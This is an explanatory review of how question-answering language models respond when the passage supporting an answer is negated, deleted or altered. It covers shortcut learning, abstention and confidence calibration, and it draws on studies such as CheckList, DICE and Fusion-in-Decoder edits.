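# Confident answers without support: how question-answering models respond when their context is altered or negated

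## Answering from a passage: support, confidence and what an edit should change

In passage-based question answering, a language model receives a question and a text, called the passage or context, and should take its answer from that text. One way to check whether the model relies on the passage is to edit the passage so that it no longer supports the answer, then ask the question again. Many models give the same answer with little or no drop in confidence.

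Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, illustrate their tests of models that read retrieved passages with the question "When was the last time the Bills won their division?" The Bills are an American football team from Buffalo, New York, and their division is the AFC East. The passage reads "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East", so the answer is 1995. If "won" becomes "did not win", the year still stands next to the same team and division, but the passage no longer supports the answer 1995.

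A passage supports an answer if a careful reader could conclude the answer from that passage. Truth is a separate matter. The actual Bills won the division in 1995, did not win it again until 2020, and have won it several times since. So 1995 was correct for the December 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Chen and colleagues searched, and it is out of date today. The edited sentence, for its part, is simply false. None of this changes what the passage supports. (A stickler could add that even the original sentence doesn't establish that 1995 was the *last* win. That's fair, but the edit still works, because it takes away the win itself.)

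### How a model arrives at "1995"

An extractive model answers by selecting a span of words in the passage. The usual training ground is *SQuAD* (2016), a collection of about 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, and *BERT* (2018) set out what became a standard design. The model turns each word i of the passage into a list of numbers, a vector Tᵢ, that depends on the word and on everything around it. Training for question answering then adds two more vectors, S for the start of an answer and E for its end. The probability that the answer starts at word i is

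P(start = i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σₖ exp(S·Tₖ)

where the sum runs over all words in the passage. The formula for the end has the same shape, with E in place of S. A span from word i to word j gets the score S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, and the model outputs the span with the highest score among those where j does not come before i. Taking logarithms shows that this is the same as picking the span with the largest product of start and end probabilities, since the two rankings differ only by a constant.

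For the Bills passage, the winning span is one word long, so "1995" is both start and end. After the edit, "1995" is still a candidate. Its vector has changed because "not" is now among the words around it, so its score could fall, but the formulas don't guarantee that it will. Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in the passage. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) pointed out in *Know What You Don't Know* that a model therefore only has to find the span that looks most related to the question, and never has to check that the text entails the answer. "1995" is the only year in the sentence, and the question begins with "when". These two cues are enough to get the answer right before the edit, and both remain after it.

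An extractive model can decline to answer only if its developers have built in that option. *BERT* uses a special marker at the beginning of the input, whose vector C stands for "no answer here". The no-answer score is S·C + E·C, and the model returns its best span only when that span's score exceeds the no-answer score by more than a threshold. The developers choose the threshold that gives the best overall accuracy on held-out questions.

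A generative model writes its answer piece by piece. The pieces are tokens, meaning words or parts of words, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer y, given the question and passage x, is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Suppose the model writes "1995" as two tokens, "19" with probability 0.9 and then "95" with probability 0.4. The whole answer then has probability 0.36. Because the model writes its answer instead of selecting it, the answer need not occur in the passage. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) draws this contrast between the two designs. A generative model can write that the passage doesn't give the year, without needing a special marker. It can also write "1995" when that year isn't in the passage, by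 drawing on stored knowledge, the facts it learned in training.

Many systems add a retrieval step. The user supplies only the question, a retriever searches a large collection such as Wikipedia, and a second component, the reader, answers from the passages it returns. One common retriever represents the question and each passage as vectors and ranks passages by their dot product with the question. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020) introduced a system whose reader processes each retrieved passage separately alongside the question and combines them only when it writes the answer. Retrieval makes the editing test harder to run properly because several passages may report the Bills' 1995 title. If an experimenter negates the claim in one of them, the others still support the answer, so a model that answers 1995 has not clearly made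 a mistake.

### Scoring answers and abstentions

Exact match is the strictest common score. As *SQuAD* defines it, an output counts if it is identical to any reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Human answers scored only 77.0%, mostly because people disagreed about inessential words, as in "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". Another score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words.

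Chen and colleagues kept only the questions that a model had first answered correctly, so exact match with the original answer stood at 100% before any edit. They then edited the passages and measured the repeat rate, the share of outputs that still matched. A high score is bad here, unlike in ordinary uses of exact match, because it means the model often kept its original answer despite the edit. Restricting the measure to questions first answered correctly matters because if a model never answered "1995" from the intact passage, its failure to give that answer after the edit reveals little. The measure can also undercount repeats. If a model writes "probably the 1995 season", it has repeated the answer, but exact match records a miss because the strings differ.

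A model can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by reporting that the passage does not contain the answer. Recent work often prompts the model to do this. *CalibraRL* (2026) has the model output "I don't know" when uncertain and classifies every response as correct, incorrect or abstaining. Identifying abstention in free text takes more judgement, and *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses another language model to do it. That model is told to count phrases like "I can't say" and responses that point out a problem with the question as abstentions, but not direct answers without enough caveats.

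When Rajpurkar and colleagues added unanswerable questions to SQuAD, they gave abstention a score of 1 on those questions and any other response 0. A model that always abstained would therefore get 48.9 F1 on their test set. So a test of abstention also has to include intact passages, where the model should answer. People scored 89.5 F1 on the same test set, which suggests that "a careful reader" is an achievable standard.

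### Three sources of confidence

Confidence is a number attached to an answer. It can come from the model's output probabilities, from a separate calibrator or from the model's response, if the model is asked to include it there.

Output probabilities are the most direct source of a confidence score, but they can be combined in several ways. Chen and colleagues used the plain product, which gives 0.36 for the two-token "1995" above. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so other researchers correct for length. One correction takes the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which gives 0.60. *CalibraRL* averages the token probabilities, which would give 0.65 for the same answer from the same model. Companies that sell access to a model sometimes hide these probabilities. In that case, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes, researchers can ask the question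 many times and estimate confidence from how often the answers agree.

A calibrator is a separate model trained to predict whether an answer is correct. Chen and colleagues built one that takes the answer's probability and an averaged internal representation of the question and passages, and estimates the chance that the answer matches the reference. The second input could in principle help it detect signs that an answer is wrong when the answer's probability does not reveal them.

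Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in writing when asked, for example "I am 80% sure". It is the only one of the three that most users see, and it is easy to misread. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), smaller instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage, whether their answers are right or wrong.

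A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration describes a set of answers, not a single answer, and that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token confidence. This comparison slightly favors token confidence, because the researchers had already adjusted it using separate questions. After they made a similar adjustment to stated confidence, its gap fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. Stated confidence also helped predict when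 a model would abstain, even after they accounted for token confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that which source looks better can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are identical. A report that confidence barely changed after an edit therefore means little unless it specifies which kind of confidence was measured.

### Four kinds of edit

An altered passage is one that has been edited so that its meaning changes and it no longer supports the original answer. How the model should respond depends on the edit.

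| Edit | The Bills passage afterwards | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Support deleted | The sentence about the 1995 title is gone | Abstain |
| Support negated | "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East" | Abstain, or flip the answer to a yes/no question |
| Support weakened | "the 1995 Bills might win the AFC East", or "will win" | Abstain or hedge |
| Answer replaced | "the 1936 Bills won the AFC East" | Switch to 1936 |

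Deletion is the edit with the clearest right response, and dataset builders have long relied on it. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) lists MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, where removing supporting paragraphs made half the questions unanswerable. Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, worked with short stories and found that later sentences sometimes repeated the deleted fact, so they first cut each story off at the supporting sentence. Extractive models can only select words that are in the text, so if the deletion had removed the answer too, the researchers put the bare answer back at the end. One of their examples becomes "Alan works in an office. park." The question is where Alan goes after work, and the right answer is "unknown". Because a stray word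 like that might reveal the edit, they also made a version in which a language model wrote a full sentence around it.

Whether a question still has an answer after a passage is negated can depend on the question's form. "When was the last time the Bills won their division?" has no answer in the negated passage, which rules out one year without giving another. For "Did the Bills win the AFC East in 1995?", the answer changes from yes to no. Chaturvedi and colleagues concentrated on yes/no questions like this. In a story about a white kitten called Cotton, they replaced the description with two sentences, the second of which was "Cotton was not white." Only about 10% of their edits simply inserted a negation, because a natural-sounding story usually needed more rewriting. Changing the verb can also reverse the answer without using "not", as in "the 1995 Bills lost the AFC East", another of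 the edits that Chen and colleagues tried.

Reasonable readers could disagree about cases of weakened support. "Might win" leaves the outcome open, so a model could abstain or mention 1995 while making clear that the passage doesn't confirm it. PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, sets a precedent by allowing the answer "maybe" when a paper's conclusion doesn't clearly support yes or no. *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations* (2024) counts those "maybe" questions as unanswerable. "Will win" is less clear, because it reads as a prediction, but someone who knows that 1995 is long past might take it as a historian's way of narrating a season that did end in a title. A model that repeats 1995 after "will win" has made a smaller mistake, if any, than one that repeats it after "did not win".

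When an edit replaces the answer in a passage, the model should switch to the new answer. Abstaining would also be a failure, because the passage still supports an answer. The Bills have existed only since 1959, so a reader who knows football would suspect a misprint in "the 1936 Bills". Chen and colleagues drew replacements at random from other answers of the same type (a date for a date, a person for a person), so some will be implausible. The task is still to answer from the passage, so the expected answer is 1936.

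### Semantic faithfulness

Chaturvedi and colleagues put the rule behind these responses into a definition. A model is semantically faithful to a text if it gives the answers that the text's meaning supports and does not give answers that it doesn't support. Write T for the text, Q for the question and ψ for an answer. "T, Q ⊨ ψ" means that ψ answers Q and follows from the content of T, and a struck-through sign, ⊭, means that it doesn't. Write M(T) for the model's version of what T means. Faithfulness then requires

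T, Q ⊨ ψ if and only if M(T), Q ⊨ ψ

The full definition also requires that rewording the question without changing its meaning leaves the answer alone. For altered passages the important consequence concerns a text T that someone changes to T′:

if T, Q ⊨ ψ but T′, Q ⊭ ψ, then M(T), Q ⊨ ψ but M(T′), Q ⊭ ψ

If the altered text no longer supports an answer, the model should stop giving it. With "1995" as ψ and "did not win" in T′, a faithful model answers 1995 before the edit but not after. Undersensitivity means keeping the same prediction when the meaning of the input has changed enough to require a different one. A model that always abstains never gives an unsupported answer, but it violates the "if and only if" whenever the passage does support one.

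When a model fails by giving the same answer with and without the supporting sentence, Chaturvedi and colleagues draw the causal conclusion that the sentence was not necessary for its answer. This seems right, but it leaves open what the model used instead, which might be stored knowledge or a year that appears near the word "Bills".

### Three claims that need different evidence

The definition covers only answers. Discussions of undersensitivity usually also cover confidence, and they tend to conflate three claims: that the answer stays the same, that confidence stays high, and that confidence falls but not enough.

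A study can establish persistence by comparing a model's outputs before and after an edit, without recording confidence, and later readers can easily credit the study with more than it measured. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models on batches of simple cases. One batch used passages like "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is." and asked who is a writer. A BERT model got 67.5% of them wrong. The reading comprehension tests report failure rates but no confidence scores, yet Chen and colleagues cite the work as showing that extractive models return unsupported answers "with high confidence". That may well be true, but it needs other evidence. Strictly speaking, the CheckList passages also weren't edits, because the researchers generated them from templates and there was no earlier answer to persist.

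Showing that confidence stays high requires the confidence score after the edit and some idea of how the same score behaves on ordinary mistakes. A small model that outputs 95% for every answer will also output 95% for the altered Bills passage, which reveals more about how it produces percentages than about how it handled "not". It also has to be clear which answer the score belongs to, because after a replacement the model should be confident in 1936, and the problem is high confidence in 1995.

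Calibration provides a standard for judging whether confidence falls far enough. After "did not win", 1995 is wrong every time, so well-calibrated confidence in it would be close to zero. A drop from 0.92 to 0.85 is far too small. The share of cases in which confidence drops doesn't show the size of the drops, so a high or low share can mislead. In their main text, Chen and colleagues write that the calibrator's score fell in only 30–40% of cases after edits like those to the Bills passage. Their appendix gives 63–70%, depending on the edit. The two ranges nearly add up to 100%, so the main text probably gives the share of cases in which the score did *not* fall. If the appendix is right, confidence usually fell, but their plot of the scores before and after the edits shows only a slight downward shift.

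## Extractive models: the same span is chosen after its sentence changes meaning

Most of the evidence on extractive models comes from three studies published between 2020 and 2022. An extractive model answers by selecting a span of the passage, so it is easy to check whether an edit changes the selection. It is harder to tell whether a wrong answer means the model missed the edit or couldn't handle the passage even before it was edited, and the studies differ mainly in how well they separate the two.

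### CheckList: two people and one "not"

A large BERT model trained on SQuAD failed 67.5% of the CheckList tests with passages like "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is." The same model scored 93.2 F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions, a strong score at the time. Ribeiro and colleagues also put the negation in the question. They gave the model passages like "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and asked who is not an actor. The model failed every time, answering "Mark" in this example.

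A model would make both errors if it followed a simple rule of finding the question's profession in the passage and returning the person next to it. This rule doesn't depend on the word "not", so it would fail every time on both tests, as the model did on negated questions. But the model was right about a third of the time on negated passages, so something else must also have affected its choices.

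Gender was one such factor. The researchers gave the model passages like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor. When the man was the one who wasn't a doctor, the model wrongly chose him 89.1% of the time. When the woman was the one who wasn't, it wrongly chose her only 3.2% of the time. The pattern reversed for secretaries, with the model wrongly choosing the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time.

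If the model always named one of the two people, it picked the man as the doctor 96.8% of the time when he was the doctor and 89.1% when he wasn't. Moving the "not" from one person to the other changed how often it picked each person by less than 8 percentage points, compared with about 36 points for secretaries. So the 3.2% failure rate mostly reflects a stereotype that happened to agree with the passage, rather than good reading. A test that negated only the woman's profession would have missed the problem with doctors.

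The model also failed on tests that didn't involve negation. It failed every time on passages like "Jeremy is more optimistic than Taylor" when the question was who is more pessimistic, and 82.9% of the time on questions about who did something first or last. Asked for the size of "a tiny purple box", it answered "purple", and it failed 82.4% of the questions of that kind. Each time, the model returned a plausible candidate but did not account for the words that determine which candidate is right.

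These results are old, and later models do much better on the same tests. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) reran the suite on a BERT-large model and reported a score of 67.6, the harmonic mean of the model's exact-match score on SQuAD and its average pass rate on the tests. That implies an average pass rate of about 56%. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) ran the suite on models trained to follow written instructions. Flan-T5-XL, a generative model with 3 billion parameters, scored 89 on the same measure when given only a task description, which requires an average pass rate of at least 80%. But the average covers more than twenty skills, and only a few involve negation, so a model could reach 80% and still fail all the negation tests.

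Each CheckList passage is two short sentences about people, with no surrounding context, while the BERT model was trained on Wikipedia paragraphs. Some of the model's failures might come from the unfamiliar format and have little to do with "not".

### Football reports with goals that never happened

*Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) deals with unfamiliar format by using three versions of every passage. A program assembled the passages, which are invented football match reports, from templates. In one report, Naomi Daniel curls in a goal from 26 metres and then Amanda Collins scores from 23 metres. The question is "Who scored the farthest goal?"

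In the baseline version, the answer is Naomi Daniel. In the intervention version, a modifier means that her goal never happened, so the answer becomes Amanda Collins. The control version leaves out the sentence about Naomi Daniel, so the answer is again Amanda Collins. The altered report still contains a correct answer, unlike the negated Bills passage, so a model that cannot abstain can pass the test.

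The researchers used six types of modification:

| Type | Replacement for "curled in" | Why there is no goal |
|---|---|---|
| Modal negation | "couldn't curl in" | She was unable to do it |
| Adverbial modification | "almost curled in" | "Almost" implies that it didn't happen |
| Implicit negation | "was prevented from curling in" | "Prevented" is negative without any "not" |
| Explicit negation | "didn't succeed in curling in" | "Not" cancels the success |
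| Polarity reversal | "lacked the nerve to curl in" | Someone who lacks the nerve to do something doesn't do it |
| Negated polarity preservation | "wouldn't find the opportunity to curl in" | Finding the opportunity would imply a goal, and "wouldn't" reverses this |

Each modification inserts one to four common words. Three of the six examples contain no form of "not", so a model that had only learned to detect that word would still miss them.

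The measure is called DICE, for Domain Independent Consistency Evaluation. Let B⁺, I⁺ and C⁺ be the sets of examples that a model answers correctly in the baseline, intervention and control versions. Then

DICE = |B⁺ ∩ I⁺ ∩ C⁺| / |B⁺ ∩ C⁺|

The denominator counts the examples for which the model gets both unmodified versions right, and the numerator counts how many of those it also gets right with the modifier. If the model can find the farthest goal both with and without Naomi Daniel's sentence, it can handle football reports and questions about distance, so those don't explain a failure when the modifier is added. An output counts as right if it contains the expected answer and is no longer than a few words, so "from 26 metres" is acceptable for "26 metres".

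In an invented example, a model sees 1,000 reports, each in three versions. It answers 700 baseline versions and 600 control versions correctly, and gets both right for 500 reports. It also answers the altered version correctly for 95 of those 500, so its DICE score is 95/500, or 19%. If it gets 35 altered versions right among the other 500 reports, its plain accuracy on altered passages is 130/1,000, or 13%, but this figure doesn't separate failures to handle the modifier from failures to understand football reports.

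Schlegel and colleagues trained 12 model configurations on four question-answering datasets and tested them on 4,200 sets of three passages. The models included versions of BERT, its successors RoBERTa and ALBERT, and the generative model T5. Their average DICE score was 19%. The best score was 40%, from a large ALBERT model trained on DROP, a dataset with many questions that require arithmetic. Choosing at random among all the names and numbers in a passage scored 5%. People answered correctly on 87% of a sample of 100 altered passages. This figure is plain accuracy, not DICE, but the researchers treat it as a lower estimate of human DICE because it assumes that people would have made no mistakes on the other two versions.

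The average DICE score rose from 14% for the smallest ALBERT model to 27% for the largest, a relative gain of 93%, while scores on the ordinary datasets rose by only about 15%. More varied training data didn't help. A model trained on a mixture of all four datasets scored 20%, compared with an average of 27% for the same model trained on each separately. Explicit negation was the easiest type of modification at 26%, and adverbs like "almost" were the hardest at 14%. As expected, reports with three modified sentences were harder than reports with one (16% versus 23%) because they had more false goals to rule out.

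On qualifying examples, 82% of the wrong answers were the answer from before the edit. The models mostly behaved as if a modifier such as "lacked the nerve to" weren't there, rather than becoming confused and choosing a wrong player at random. In the invented example, about 332 of the 405 failures would be repeats. Multiplying the two real averages (81% failures, 82% of them repeats) gives a repeat rate of about 66%.

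A weakness of DICE is that a model can get the baseline and control right without much understanding. The researchers suggest that a model might learn to choose the name next to the largest number and the word "goal". This rule gives Naomi Daniel in the baseline, where 26 is the largest number, and Amanda Collins in the control, where 23 is the largest. Both answers are right, so the example qualifies, but the rule then fails on the altered version. A low DICE score therefore doesn't show whether a model understood the report and misread one word, or got the first two answers right without understanding it.

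### Deleting or reversing the supporting sentence

Chaturvedi and colleagues used two datasets of human-written text. CoQA contains conversations in which each question about a story can depend on earlier ones, and HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Both datasets mark the sentences that support each answer. The researchers tested the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (another model of the same generation).

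In the deletion test, the correct output is "unknown". The table shows the percentage of CoQA questions for which the output exactly matched the original answer, followed by how often the model answered "unknown" when only the answer remained.

| Model | Supporting sentence present | Deleted, bare answer put back | Deleted, answer put in a new sentence | "Unknown", bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
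| BERT-base | 67.1 | 48.2 | 44.3 | 2.0 |
| BERT-large | 72.1 | 57.8 | 46.3 | 3.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.1 | 51.1 | 28.2 | 16.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.3 | 55.7 | 32.0 | 22.4 |
| XLNet-base | 74.2 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 14.0 |
| XLNet-large | 78.5 | 44.3 | 42.4 | 31.7 |

The models still gave the original answer about half the time, but the percentages include questions that a model got wrong to begin with. If every match after deletion had also been a match before it, the models would have repeated their initially correct answers between about 56% (XLNet-large) and 80% (BERT-large) of the time. Those are upper estimates, since some models may have found an answer only after the researchers put it back by itself.

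Putting the answer back in the story allows an extractive model to repeat it, which the model couldn't otherwise do even if it failed to detect that anything was missing. But this may also bias the test, because a lone "1967." at the end of a story may lead a model to choose it over a span it would otherwise have chosen.

On HotpotQA, RoBERTa-large matched the original answer more often after the evidence was deleted (70.0%) than before (64.5%). Deletion made the answer easier to find, presumably because it now stood alone at the end. When a language model wrote a full sentence around the answer, the figure dropped to 18.4%. The bare-answer test therefore exaggerates the problem for RoBERTa, but it seems roughly fair for BERT and XLNet, whose HotpotQA scores stayed above 50% with full sentences.

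The full sentences also produced some of the clearest failures. One story originally reported that Dhaka was twice the capital of Bengal. The replacement sentence was about having to read a book twice, and RoBERTa-base still answered "twice" when asked how many times Dhaka had been the capital. In another case, the new sentence was about someone who hadn't seen their family in almost a year, and XLNet-large gave "almost a year" as the length of a boy's friendship with his puppy. A few of the generated sentences are less convincing as tests. For example, "Spike Lee is a highly acclaimed filmmaker" gives a reader some reason to answer "Spike Lee" when asked who created a film.

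A more serious objection is that the models had little chance to learn to answer "unknown". Only 1.26% of the CoQA training questions have that answer, and none of the HotpotQA questions do. This doesn't make their answers any better supported, but it does mean that the deletion results say as much about the training data as about the design of the models. (Training on deleted passages raises the share of "unknown" above 90% in the bare-answer test.)

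The researchers also compared the models' internal vectors for the special marker, which helps a model decide whether to answer "unknown", before and after the deletion. They measured the change with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. On CoQA the averages were between 0.88 and 0.98, so the vector hardly changed even though the story had lost the fact in question. It changed most in RoBERTa-large and XLNet-large, the two models that answered "unknown" most often, and least in the two BERT models, which almost never did. Six models are too few to support a firm conclusion, but this pattern would be expected if the signal for abstaining depends on that vector.

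For the negation test, Chaturvedi and colleagues rewrote the supporting text for 275 yes/no questions from CoQA and 159 from HotpotQA so that the right answer switched. Accuracy on CoQA fell by about 20 points for every model, for example from 94.2% to 72.7% for RoBERTa-large. On HotpotQA, it fell by 16 to 37 points.

These drops understate the effect because accidental gains hide some of the losses. A model that answers "no" both times, for example, may be wrong before the edit and right after it. A better measure is how often a model failed to give the new answer to questions it first got right. The published figures imply failure rates of 29% to 47% on CoQA and 42% to 90% on HotpotQA. BERT-base, for instance, answered 68.6% of the original HotpotQA questions correctly but got both versions right only 8.8% of the time. Most HotpotQA questions are about whether two things share a property.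 In one, the researchers changed "magazine" to "book" in the description of *The Memory of Our People*, and RoBERTa-large still answered that both it and *Hot Rod* were magazines.

Some edits don't settle the new answer. In one CoQA story, the researchers changed a door that was "apparently kicked in" to an open door, which left the possibility that the killers had been invited in. They count "no" as the right answer to whether someone broke into the house, but a careful reader might well say that the story leaves it open. In another story, the characters originally wrote a letter and sent it in a bottle. In the edited version, they "never found a suitable bottle", and the expected answer to "Did they write back?" is "no", although they could have written the letter without sending it.

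Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the models could generally handle simple insertions of "not" but had trouble with subtler rewriting. Their counts don't really support this. About 25 of the 275 CoQA edits simply added or removed "no" or "not". RoBERTa-large failed to switch its answer on 6 of these (about 24%) and on 67 of the other 250 or so (about 27%). With so few simple edits, the difference could easily be chance.

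### Matching the answer type near the question's words

All three studies point to a similar cause. The models select a phrase of the right type near words from the question, without interpreting the sentence. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the example of "What color was X?", which a model answers by finding a color word not too far from a mention of X.

*Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (2017), which predates BERT, describes a basic system that takes the expected answer type from the question ("who", "when", "what year") and scores every short span in the passage against it. The system also averages the five words on each side of the span, so a nearby "not" is only one of five words in an average. *Can Edge Probing Tasks Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* (2021) describes an even simpler procedure, which chooses the sentence most similar to the question and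 then picks something of the right type from it, such as a person for "who" or a place for "where". On the Bills passage, this procedure returns 1995 with or without the "not".

This explanation fits the deletion results well, because "twice" is the right type of answer to "how many times" and may be the only candidate left once the supporting sentence is gone. The explanation also fits the CheckList error in which Mark is "not an actor", but there the model must have used the nearby word "actor" to choose between Aaron and Mark, since both are people.

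In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) compared three shortcuts: choosing an answer from the first sentence, from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, or because it is the only phrase of the right type. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that all three shortcuts could solve, then tested them on questions that only one could solve. The models did best when the answer was in the first sentence. They also did better when either of the other shortcuts worked than when none did, so they had learned a mixture of the three.

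The researchers then estimated how much information, in thousands of bits, a model needs to learn each shortcut. For BERT on SQuAD, position took 4.65, word matching 4.94 and type matching 5.75. Position was the easiest to learn in that case and type matching the hardest, but for RoBERTa word matching was easier than position.

Position could also explain some of the earlier results. Naomi Daniel appears in the first sentence of her report, and Aaron appears in the first sentence of "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is." But when the question was who is not an actor, the model chose Mark from the second sentence, although the right answer, Aaron, was in the first. We can't tell from a repeated answer alone which shortcut a model used, because inserting "not" leaves the answer's type, its position and almost all of the nearby words unchanged.

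### Why training doesn't correct it

A model would have to give up these shortcuts if they often led to wrong answers in training. Schlegel and colleagues checked how often that happens. They first confirmed that the training data included adverbs like "almost", which appeared in 5% of the training passages in SQuAD and DROP, 14% in HotpotQA and 22% in NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

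They then took 400 passages in which such a modifier appeared within 100 characters of the expected answer, and checked the 647 questions about them by hand. The modifier changed the answer to only one question. In another 4%, the dataset's answer ignored the modifier, so a model that accounted for it would have lost points. A model trained only on these questions could therefore learn to ignore words like "almost".

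BERT can learn to change its answer when a modifier changes a sentence's meaning. The same researchers trained a base-size model on 12,000 football reports in both baseline and altered versions. Its DICE score was 98%, which means that when it could answer the two unmodified versions, the modifier almost never misled it. Its accuracy on all the altered passages was 79%, below the 87% for people. Part of its success came from regularities in how the program generated the reports. A model that saw the passages but not the words of the questions still got 28% of the altered versions right, compared with 5% for random choice.

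Such training may also teach little beyond the patterns it covers. When Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT-large on CheckList's reading tests, the best methods raised its combined score from 67.6 to above 90 on the skills covered in training. When they held out whole classes of skill, such as negation, and trained on the others, none of the 24 combinations of training setup and method they tried significantly improved the combined score on the held-out classes.

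## Generative models that read retrieved passages

Generative models can write an answer instead of selecting a span, and those that read many passages can weigh them against each other. Chen and colleagues tested whether these abilities help by editing the verbs in the passages read by one of the best question-answering systems of the time. Most of the system's answers stayed the same.

### One answer from a hundred passages

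The system was Fusion-in-Decoder, from *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*. It builds on T5, a generative model whose encoder turns text into vectors and whose decoder uses those vectors to write the output. A retriever fetches up to 100 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. The system adds the question and the article's title to each passage and encodes each combined text separately. It then joins the encoded texts into one long sequence, and the decoder uses the whole sequence to write a single answer.

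Encoding passages separately saves a lot of computation, because an encoder compares every token with every other token in the same text. A hundred texts of 250 tokens (the maximum length) make 100 × 250² = 6.25 million pairs, whereas one text of 25,000 tokens would make 625 million. This makes it practical to read many passages, which improves accuracy. Going from 10 passages to 100 raised exact match by 3.5 points on Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches, and by 6 points on TriviaQA, which contains quiz questions. Most extractive systems stopped improving at 10 to 20 passages.

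The encoder processes the question and "did not win" together, so the model has access to the negation. But the decoder always writes the most probable next token, so "1995" can become much less probable and still be the answer if no alternative becomes more probable, and a repeat rate doesn't measure that drop.

Fusion-in-Decoder also mostly copies its answers from the retrieved passages, although it can generate any text. On Natural Questions, 96.6% of its answers appeared word for word in the passages. For 11% of the questions, none of the 100 passages contained the right answer, but the model still copied an answer from them on 82.9% of these questions.

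### Editing the main verb

Chen and colleagues automated the edits with a program that first ran a dependency parser on each sentence containing the answer. The parser links each word to the word it depends on, except the root, which depends on nothing and is usually the main verb. In "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East", the root is "won". The program skipped sentences whose root wasn't a verb, which were about 40% of the total. Many of these were probably built around "was", because parsers of this type usually treat the noun or adjective after "was" as the root.

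If the root was a verb, the program made one of four edits:

- **Negation:** it put "do not", "does not" or "did not" before the verb.
- **Modality:** it added "may" or "might".
- **Future:** it added "will".
- **Infilling:** it replaced the verb with a blank, and a language model filled the blank, for example with "lost".

The first three edits also required the verb's base form, so "won" became "win". In phrases like "had won", the program changed the helping verb instead.

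These edits leave the answer and almost everything around it in place, so if the model changes its answer, the verb is the likely reason. But the main verb isn't always the one that supports the answer. In the invented sentence "The Bills, who won the AFC East in 1995, lost to Pittsburgh in the playoffs", the main verb is "lost", so the program would write "did not lose to Pittsburgh" and leave the 1995 title unchanged. A model that still answered 1995 would be right, but the test would count its answer as a repeat. Infilling has a similar problem, because a language model could fill the blank with "clinched", which means much the same as "won".

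Chen and colleagues treat every edit as removing support for the answer, but they don't report having people check this. They also don't report how well people score on the edited passages, whereas people are known to have scored 87% on the altered football reports. The repeat rates are therefore probably somewhat too high, and someone would have to read the edited passages to find out by how much.

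### How often the answer stayed the same

Because the program skipped some sentences, many questions still had at least one unedited sentence containing the answer. Chen and colleagues call this partial coverage. Under full coverage, the program edited every sentence that contained the answer. The table shows how often, in percent, the model repeated its original answer.

| Edit | Full coverage, 1 passage | Full coverage, 100 passages | Partial coverage, 1 passage | Partial coverage, 100 passages |
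|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 74.7 | 71.3 | 82.5 | 86.8 |
| Modality | 88.8 | 84.1 | 89.9 | 92.5 |
| Future | 90.7 | 86.9 | 91.9 | 94.0 |
| Infilling | 87.0 | 84.7 | 88.7 | 93.2 |

When the model read 100 passages with every answer sentence negated, it still gave its original answer 71% of the time. This is close to the repeat rate of about 66% for the mostly extractive models that read the football reports, although the two tests differ too much to compare exactly. The model did use the passages, because it returned the original answer only 2.4% of the time when the researchers replaced that answer in every passage. So its answer depended heavily on which year appeared in the passages, and much less on the claims made about that year.

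The other 29% of cases aren't necessarily successes. Chen and colleagues don't report what the model wrote instead, but it almost always copied its answers from the passages, so for questions like the Bills one, it probably named another year most of the time. The new answer was no better than the old one unless one of the passages supported that year.

Some answers may also have changed simply because the text had changed. The experiment didn't control for this with an edit that keeps the meaning, such as "the 1995 Bills duly won the AFC East". The future edit is a rough substitute, because "will win" gives little reason to prefer another year. It changed the answer in 13% of cases, compared with 29% for negation. By this estimate, the meaning of "not" explains a changed answer in only about 16% of cases.

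Partial coverage gives higher repeat rates, but they reveal less, because an unedited passage may still support the original answer. (Chen and colleagues describe the partial group in two ways: as all questions with at least one edited sentence, or as only those that also kept an unedited one. The negation figures for one passage fit only the second description. Under the first, full-coverage questions would make up about 85% of the group, and its repeat rate couldn't exceed 79%.)

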